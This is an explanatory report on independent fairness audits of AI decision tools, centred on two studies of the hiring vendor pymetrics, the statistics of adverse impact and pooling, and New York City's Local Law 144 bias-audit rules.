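# Third-party audits of AI for fairness and hidden bias in high-risk uses

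## What an outside fairness audit is and what it measures

Employers, hospitals, lenders, welfare offices and police forces use AI systems to help decide whom to hire, treat, lend to, investigate or identify. In a third-party fairness audit, people who neither built nor use such a system examine how it treats different groups of people. They work from stated questions and report what they find. The vendor is the organisation that builds and sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. If either has claimed that the system is fair, the auditor can check that claim.

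Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for a job and buys software to rank them, so that a recruiter reads only the top half. The vendor says the tool is fair, but that claim is too vague to test. The vendor might mean that it is fair to women compared with men, to Black applicants, or to Asian women in particular. Fairness might mean passing the same share of each group, or missing the same share of good applicants in each. The claim might cover only the ranking, or the whole process up to a job offer.

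Vague claims about bias were common when Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments in April 2019 for *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*. Eight vendors mentioned bias without giving specifics, four referred to adverse impact or legal compliance, and three did not mention the subject. Only three named a specific measure that an outsider could calculate, the four-fifths rule explained below.

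An audit's result depends as much on the stage of hiring it examines as on the measure it uses. Raghavan and colleagues divide hiring into sourcing (finding candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. Suppose a screening tool advances 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and managers then hire ten of those men and five of those women. The vendor's claim is true only of the screening, because men were hired at twice the rate of women. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that a "fair" shortlist can move bias to a later stage that nobody is measuring. They cite a review of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those experiments followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

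### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

Vecchione and colleagues observe that people use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, and the usual labels for auditors do not help much. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls a consultancy under contract to the developer a "second-party" auditor and keeps "third-party" for organisations with no such contract. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) uses "third-party" for an independent auditor with inside information, and proposes "black box audit" for an audit by someone who sees only what a customer sees. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), work by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally counted as auditing at all, although it has exposed many of the known weaknesses. It is more informative to know how an audit was funded, what access the auditor had, and what was published.

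| Kind of audit | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The vendor or deployer | The same organisation | The same organisation |
| Commissioned external | The vendor or deployer | The client, within a contract | Depends on the contract |
| Adversarial external | The auditor or its funders | Nobody; the auditor uses public or customer access | The auditor |
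| Government | The state | The law, or an agreement | The agency, within legal limits |

Outsiders trust internal auditors the least, even though internal auditors can usually see the most. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, attribute this distrust partly to uneven methods and partly to organisations rarely sharing the results. A commissioned auditor comes from outside, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the contract typically fixes the scope of the work, and the client pays for it.

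Some arrangements fall between these categories. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used data supplied by the hiring vendor pymetrics. The data agreement protected confidential company information but gave the vendor no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. Knowing that the vendor controlled access to the data but not the conclusions is much more useful to a reader than the label "independent".

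Adversarial auditors don't need a company's permission to test its product, but the company can dispute whether they tested it properly. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product and got 28 false matches to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default setting of 80%, and that real users would probably do the same. Vecchione and colleagues, who recount the dispute, conclude that audits are most meaningful when they test a system under actual conditions of use. That seems right, though auditors then have to find out what those conditions are.

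Government auditors can have legal powers that journalists lack. Under US federal guidelines on employee selection, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group, and have them ready for inspection. If an employer keeps no such records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

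### Checking a claim and searching for bias

An auditor may be doing either of two jobs, and a good result in one is not evidence of a good result in the other. One job is checking a claim, which requires a precise criterion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes such a criterion as one that lets the auditor form an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets it. An example is "For every job we filled last year, the tool advanced women at at least 80% of the rate for men," because the answer is yes or no and a second auditor with the same data should reach the same one.

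Looking for latent bias is an open-ended search for disparities that nobody has named and that the usual summary figures do not show. One method is disaggregation, which means computing results separately for each job, place, period or subgroup. Another is the paired test, in which the auditor submits two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outcomes. If the auditor finds nothing, bias may still exist in places they did not check, and how much they can check depends on their access to the system and the number of cases.

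Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. An auditor who makes twenty comparisons where no real difference exists should expect about one to fall below the conventional 5% significance threshold by chance. Bommasani and colleagues examine each job separately, so they also report their counts after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard procedure that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

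### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure uses only counts of who applied and who advanced. A group's selection rate is the number of its members the system advances divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

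Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, that is, of a substantial disadvantage to one group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The women in the example sit exactly on the line. Had the tool advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. A verdict that turns on one applicant is plainly fragile, and so statisticians ask a further question: how large a gap would chance alone produce if the tool gave both groups the same prospects? The usual answer comes from the two-sample z-test:

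z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the higher and lower selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap due to chance. When z reaches 1.96, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time, and analysts call the difference statistically significant. In the example, p = 0.45, the denominator is about 0.070, and z = 1.42, which is well below 1.96.

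| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 4.95 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 |

The second and third rows have the same ratio, but an auditor can rule out luck with any confidence only when there are a thousand applicants in each group. In the last row, the gap is small but unlikely to be due to luck. Bommasani and colleagues count a job as showing adverse impact only when the ratio is under 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

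Specialists disagree about whether to give more weight to the four-fifths ratio or to statistical significance. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio, because with thousands of applicants even trivial differences become statistically significant. Courts give more weight to significance tests, according to Watkins, McKenna and Chen's *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than one-fifth may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on AI hiring tools, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

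The impact ratio can hide large differences in rejection rates when a tool rejects few people. Watkins and colleagues point out that computing the ratio on rejections instead of selections gives a different number. A tool that advances 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women looks fair, with an impact ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often as men. The choice of comparison group can also change the result. To judge whether a fire service in Brooklyn hires too few women, one could compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts have thrown out cases that chose too broad a population.

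### Equal errors, calibration and why they conflict

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to select the same share of every group, which means an impact ratio of 1. Selection rates don't show whether the tool picked the right people. Two other families of measures take into account whether its predictions were correct.

Equal error rates means that the false negative rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group. The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the system turns down, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it lets through. Calibration means that a given score means the same thing for every group. For example, if 80% of the men with a particular high score turn out to do the job well, so do 80% of the women with that score. Predictive parity is similar, but requires only that the same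 share of each group do well among all those who score above a chosen cut-off.

A tool generally cannot meet all of these requirements, even though each sounds like a minimum. For example, a job might draw 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would do it well, and 100 from group B, of whom 35 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. One tool is calibrated, and a second has equal error rates. Both give the same results for group A.

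| | Group A, either tool | Group B, calibrated tool | Group B, equal-error tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, suitable | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| High score, unsuitable | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Low score, suitable | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Low score, unsuitable | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| Suitable, among high scorers | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Suitable, among low scorers | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 43% | 20% |
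| False positive rate | 20% | 8% | 20% |

With the calibrated tool, a recruiter can interpret scores the same way for both groups, but a suitable applicant from group B is more than twice as likely to be overlooked as one from group A. The equal-error tool removes that disadvantage, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of suitability for group B than for group A. The impact ratio for group B is 0.50 with the calibrated tool and 0.82 with the equal-error tool, so only the equal-error tool passes the four-fifths rule. A tool that made no mistakes would also fail the rule, because it would select 50 people from group A and 35 from group B, a ratio of 0.70.

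Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a scoring system, however well designed, can be both calibrated in two groups and balanced in its errors only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the paper, balance means that suitable people receive the same average score in each group, and so do unsuitable people.

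Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its suitable members and x the average score of its unsuitable members, with scores expressed as probabilities. In a calibrated system, the average score over the whole group equals the base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, this is possible only with perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that calibration and balance can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and that the result applies to human judges as much as to software.

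The best-known public quarrel over algorithmic fairness turned on this point. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that its high-risk ratings were right equally often for both races, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed 6,150 of the cases, which ProPublica had made public, and found both sides correct on their own measure. At any cut-off, the error rates obey the identity

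FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. With PPV and FNR equal, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. None of this settles whether COMPAS was acceptable. What the records count as reoffending depends on whom the police arrest, so some of the gap in base rates may reflect policing, and the identity cannot separate the two.

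Auditors need to name the measure of fairness they use, because without one a vendor can nearly always defend calling a system "fair" and a critic can nearly always dispute it. The choice of measure also depends on who a mistake harms. Chouldechova considers statistical parity natural for employment or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Error rates matter most where a wrong high-risk label brings a heavier penalty.

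### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and "high-risk" uses

US employment law uses terms that overlap with the statistical ones but don't match them exactly. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, as a ranking tool designed to deduct points from women would do. Disparate impact arises when a rule that never mentions the trait disproportionately excludes one group and the job does not justify the rule. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The power company had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate.

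A disparate-impact claim now has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. An impact ratio bears only on the first step, which is why Watkins and colleagues object to software toolkits that label the ratio itself "disparate impact". The EEOC guidance warned that an employer could be liable for a tool it bought from a vendor, even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool caused no disparity.

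The doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. An employer who finds a disparity and corrects it by treating the groups differently risks a claim of disparate treatment. New Haven discarded a fire department promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

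That tension is central to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June. It concludes that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race, and that disparate impact should count only as a sign of likely intent. The opinion is not a court ruling, and it acknowledges that the guidelines were still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change projected to take effect from January 2027. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, maintains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Civil Rights Act's own disparate-impact provisions still protect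 applicants screened by AI systems. Whatever happens to the guidelines, auditors can keep computing impact ratios, but the legal weight of a low ratio may change.

The term "high-risk" comes from the EU's AI Act, which applies it to uses in which errors could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, and imposes extra duties on the systems involved. According to Verma and colleagues, these uses include biometric identification, law enforcement, welfare and other government services, health care, hiring and education. The label depends on what a system is used for rather than how well it performs, so a hiring tool with an impeccable record is still high-risk.

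## Two independent studies of the hiring vendor pymetrics

Outside researchers have examined the hiring vendor pymetrics twice. In 2020 a team from Northeastern University read the company's code and concluded that pymetrics tested its models for bias in the way it claimed. In 2026 another group published an analysis of the recommendations pymetrics had made about real applicants, and found adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions it could test. These findings can both be right, because the 2020 team checked what pymetrics did before it released a model, not the recommendations the model later made.

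### From games to a recommendation

pymetrics sells employers a way to screen applicants without reading their CVs. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, from which the company measures traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. In one game they pop balloons, as a test of their appetite for risk.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics turns this play into a recommendation. The employer chooses employees who do the job well, typically 50 to 100, and has them play the games. pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The code the auditors saw used 64 features of gameplay. An applicant who plays like the chosen employees gets a high score, and pymetrics converts the score into a label such as "recommended" or "not recommended" for the employer.

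The label matters because few employers can look at every applicant. In their 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues found that a position drew 2,404 applications on average. They treat "not recommended" as equivalent to rejection, reasoning that a hiring manager is unlikely to consider those applicants further.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate group of past players who have stated their race and sex. The group usually has more than 10,000 members, with equal proportions from each category. The model passes if the impact ratio for the least successful group is at least 0.8, both when the model recommends the top half of scorers and when it recommends the top 30%. If a model fails, pymetrics looks for another, and if none passes, it releases none. The company's fairness claim was that every model it put into use had passed this test.

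### What the Northeastern auditors tested

Christo Wilson and three colleagues audited that claim in the summer of 2020. They had white-box access, meaning they could look inside the system as well as at its outputs. pymetrics gave them source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are documents where a data scientist runs code and records the results while building a model. One notebook was a blank template, and six came from recent client projects. pymetrics had picked five of those six at random and added the other because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The eighth notebook came with the data behind it, and the auditors spent most of their time on that one. Afterwards, they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the notebooks matched real practice.

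They had five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could bad training data get a biased model past the test?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model?
- Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the test?

The auditors read the code and found that it calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories. The training data contained no information about race or sex and no overt proxies such as postcodes. pymetrics used demographic data only to test models.

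The auditors acted as a dishonest client to find out whether bad data could defeat the test. Such a client might supply gameplay from employees who all belonged to one demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 employees. The auditors fed manipulated employee data into the system and could not get a biased model through. In some attempts, the software found a model that passed the test despite the bad data. In others, it found none, so the release could not go ahead.

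The code offered less protection against pymetrics' own staff. The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading the model anyway, and the production system did not repeat the test. The company relied instead on manual review, in which the data scientist filled in a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist reviewed the checklist and the notebook before release. The auditors thought this gave reasonable protection against negligence and malice, but they were judging the design of the review and did not test it by submitting a bad model.

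In reviewing data preparation, the auditors looked mainly at missing values. Players sometimes skip a game, and pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more missing data than others and that groups often played the games differently, so the overall median could misrepresent some groups more than others. They repeated the bias test on one model using several other ways of filling the gaps. The results changed little, and the model still passed when it recommended only the top fifth of scorers.

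The auditors could not settle whether the test group resembled actual job applicants, because it contained only past players who had chosen to answer a demographic survey. pymetrics supplied an internal study suggesting that willingness to answer did not vary much between groups, along with figures showing that players came from 191 countries and many occupations. The auditors found this reassuring but not conclusive. They also cited pymetrics' statement that it rechecked models against real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, which they considered a further protection.

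In their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to stated limits. They added that the process produced models that conform to the four-fifths rule. Their evidence supports this for pymetrics' test group, but they did not measure whether the models also conformed among applicants for a particular job.

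### What the auditors agreed not to examine

The audit had extensive limits, several of which the team agreed with pymetrics before starting. The team would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or of the impact ratio as a measure. Raghavan and Kim (2024) later criticised reliance on tests of this kind in *Limitation of the "Four-Fifths Rule"*. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, they discuss how such tests may obscure algorithmic discrimination.

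The auditors also agreed not to examine intersectional groups such as Black women or Asian men. They explained that US regulators did not recognise such combinations as protected categories. pymetrics was interested in exploring them, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that the regulations did not require might have exposed it to legal challenge. The exclusion mattered in the 2026 data, where 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The corresponding figure for Black men was 35%. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped applicants by race alone, the figure for Black applicants was 26%. That figure is not strictly comparable with the other two, because the analysis by race and sex measured each group against the most successful combination of race and sex.

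The audit also did not cover whether the games measure anything useful for a job. The auditors were computer scientists and said this was beyond their expertise. Passing this audit would therefore not help an employer show in court that the screening was job-related.

Most importantly, the auditors did not examine the rechecks that pymetrics said it performed after release, even though they relied mainly on those rechecks to address the concern that the test group might not resemble real applicants.

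### How the contracts protected the researchers

An auditor who works with a vendor's consent needs a way to show that the vendor did not control the findings. Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, before the work started. Wilson's public web page *Algorithm Audits* includes the contract, the work plan, the budget and Wilson's agreement not to work for a competitor. Bommasani and colleagues printed their data agreement with pymetrics as an appendix to their paper.

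| | 2020 audit | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | pymetrics gave the university a grant, all of it before seeing the findings | The data agreement provides for no payment |
| Questions | pymetrics agreed the scope but did not know the tests in advance | The agreement named repeated rejection as the focus and also allowed "various group-level analyses" |
| Review before publication | pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly | pymetrics had 30 days to request removal of confidential information, and could seek up to 30 more to file a patent |
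| Final wording | The auditors decided | The researchers decided, apart from confidential information |
| What stayed secret | Source code, data and internal manuals | The data, which the researchers could not pass on |

The 30-day period in the 2020 contract follows a custom in computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish it. The period protects applicants as well as the vendor, provided the deadline is firm and the researchers can publish even if the vendor does nothing.

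Secrecy about the tests was also valuable. pymetrics knew that the auditors would look at how it trained and tested models and that they might use fake data, but it did not know what they would try. During their introduction to the company, the auditors asked only general questions to avoid revealing their plans.

Either side could end the 2026 agreement on 30 days' notice, and the university would then have had to stop using the data. A vendor can use such a clause to cut research short even when the researchers have the right to publish. In this case, pymetrics supplied the data and the researchers completed the study.

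The obvious objection to the 2020 audit is that pymetrics paid for it and helped write the published paper, four of whose eight authors worked for the company. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that taking money would raise legitimate concerns about their objectivity. They took it partly because a precedent of unpaid audits would exclude people who couldn't afford to work for free, and because graduate students were doing some of the work. According to a note in the paper, the pymetrics authors contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors wrote the separate final report alone, but removed a section on model training from the public version at pymetrics' request.

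That report's verdict matches the joint paper's, so there is little reason to think that co-authorship changed the findings. The vendor's involvement more plausibly influenced the questions, since pymetrics had to agree to the scope and could then cite the result. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics said that the company had hired the Northeastern team to audit its tests and ensure that they had no disparate impact on race or gender. A reader of the article could easily assume that the auditors had checked how real applicants fared.

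### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues did check this in their 2026 study, using records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records included each applicant's score and recommendation, and the race of those who had stated it.

pymetrics' recommendations show no problem under the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled. The company recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90. These figures agree with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers, who reported only aggregate results.

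The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues calculated a separate impact ratio for each position. They applied the four-fifths rule and the significance test, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The percentages of positions in this table are therefore based on the positions they tested, not all 1,746.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
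| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| With adverse impact, before correction for multiple tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| With adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications to those positions, after correction | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Shortfall in recommendations | 11,513 (7.4%) | 29,320 (3.7%) |

The shortfall is how many more of a group's applications pymetrics would have recommended if, in the positions with adverse impact, it had recommended that group at the same rate as the most successful group. The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all applications from the group. The shortfall is a better guide to the size of the harm than the row above it, which includes people whom pymetrics recommended. For Black applicants, 26% of applications went to positions with adverse impact, while the shortfall was 7% of applications.

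Public summaries have misstated some of these numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

A position that does not appear in the count may still have a problem. Suppose 100 White people and 10 Black people apply, and pymetrics recommends a little over half of them. The gap between the two groups' recommendation rates would have to reach about 32 percentage points to be statistically significant. Splitting data into small groups reveals disparities that an average hides, but makes each one harder to confirm.

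### How pooling hides a disparity

A simple example shows how a vendor can pass overall and fail in every job. Two jobs each attract 100 White and 100 Black applicants:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for the less successful group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
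| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and each gap is statistically significant. When the auditor combines the results for the two jobs, the disparities cancel out. But the disparity in job A still affects Black applicants for that job, who may have had no interest in job B.

The researchers use examples like this one to explain their result. In an interview by Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, co-author Sarah Bana described a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said this was roughly the pattern they had found. Their published counts suggest a somewhat different explanation. Only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, against 82 for Black applicants, so there were few strong disparities in the opposite direction to offset those against Black applicants.

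Dilution fits those counts better. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 White and 100 Black applicants, and the tool favours White applicants in all of them. In nine jobs it recommends 58 White and 55 Black applicants, and in the tenth it recommends 60 and 35. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.58, but the pooled ratio is 0.91 because the gaps in the other nine jobs are much smaller.

Pooling results across jobs can also produce a false alarm. If a vendor recommends 80% of every racial group for one job and 20% of every group for another, the rates for each job don't differ by race. But if three-quarters of the White applicants apply for the first job and three-quarters of the Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates are 65% and 35%, a ratio of 0.54. Vendors therefore also have reason to want separate results for each job.

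Bommasani and colleagues say that using only pooled figures is an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidelines, which assess adverse impact job by job. But they note that under official guidance on New York City's mandatory bias audits, auditors apparently should merge data from different positions and employers. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the cases of adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact after correction. The overall ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

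### Why both studies can be right

Pooling explains why the 2026 results differ from pymetrics' own earlier analysis. It does not explain why they differ from the Northeastern audit, although Bommasani and colleagues suggest on their project page that it does. The Northeastern team examined how pymetrics tested individual models, and it ran its own statistical tests on one of them. It did not average results across positions.

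The more likely explanation is that a model can pass on the test group and fail among the people who apply for a particular job. The test group included people who had applied for many kinds of work in many countries. Applicants for an analyst's job at one bank are a narrower set, and the differences between racial groups in how they play the games may be larger or smaller than in the test group. One model could also serve several positions. The 2026 data cover 1,746 positions but only 555 models, so a single test before release often had to cover several sets of applicants.

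Chance also affects which positions fall below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A model that would recommend 60% of White and 49% of Black applicants in the long run has an impact ratio of 0.82, so it would pass on a large test group. But in a position with 200 applicants from each group, the observed ratio would fall below 0.8 about 40% of the time. The gap would then usually be statistically significant, because the significance test checks whether the two rates differ at all, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. The correction for multiple tests removes only some of these cases. A few of the 82 positions may therefore involve models whose true ratios were just above 0.8. Those models would still have put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but a slightly smaller one than the four-fifths rule is designed to catch.

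The rechecks after release should have detected the larger and more persistent failures. Bommasani and colleagues count disparities over the whole period, so their results don't show whether pymetrics noticed any of them and replaced the models. An audit of the rechecks could have shown whether it did.

The study does not show what caused the disparities. Bana told Smith she guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She gave the example of risk, which looks different to someone living at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. She also noted that pymetrics trains its models on each employer's existing staff, who may not be a diverse group. The 2020 audit contains some support for the proxy idea. In the one dataset the auditors examined closely, gameplay features differed significantly between racial groups in 17.5% or 33.4% of comparisons, depending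 on the statistical test. The auditors were investigating missing data, and they concluded, correctly for that question, that the differences did not stop the model from passing.

### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

The researchers had originally set out to study whether applicants who fail with one employer also fail with others that use the same vendor. They call it systemic rejection when an applicant is not recommended for any position they apply for. pymetrics stored an applicant's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so someone who applied again within that time did not get to replay the games. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, and an applicant to both would have received the same score.

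Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average, so a rough calculation suggests that only about 3% of people would fail all four if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than independence would predict at every number of applications.

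Their most quoted figure is that 4% of people who applied for ten positions failed with all ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people. The result for four applications is much stronger evidence because it is based on more than 35,000 people.

It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants may be less suited to the jobs they choose, and competent recruiters working independently would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with a field experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment roughly matched the baseline, which treats rejections as independent. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, unlike real ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had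 no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. It does not affect their calculation of adverse impact, which requires only selection rates.

They also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs those people had never applied for. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people for whom this worked. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

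An employer that audited its own use of pymetrics could not have found this pattern, because only the vendor had data showing what happened to the same person at different employers.

### Limits of the 2026 study and the vendor's response

About 60% of applicants in the data had no recorded race, although pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors in 2020 that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Part of the difference may be that employers could decide whether pymetrics collected demographic data. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because the missing data forced them to leave out many applicants and positions. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from people who do not.

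The study measures recommendations, not hires. Employers used the labels in different ways, with some dividing applicants into three or five tiers. The researchers could not see whom employers interviewed or hired. A manager might have overruled a recommendation or made the disparity worse.

The findings also do not establish that any employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether the models predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. US law may not have covered many of the jobs. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a usable benchmark for such jobs, but a failure abroad does not have the same legal meaning.

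The data end in December 2022, a few months after Harver acquired pymetrics, so they cannot show how the product performs now. Harver has since had a further outside audit, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), under the city's rules.

Harver did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the 2026 findings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*). The radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics before publishing *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Bana told Marketplace that the company actively tries to eliminate bias but that its algorithm still ends up with some.

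## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

Both outside studies of pymetrics depended on the company's cooperation, whereas New York City requires audits by law. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain software to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers must publish the results, but researchers have found few audits, and many of those reveal little about how a particular employer's applicants fared.

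### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer with such a tool has three duties:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool every year.
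- It must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website before using the tool.
- It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

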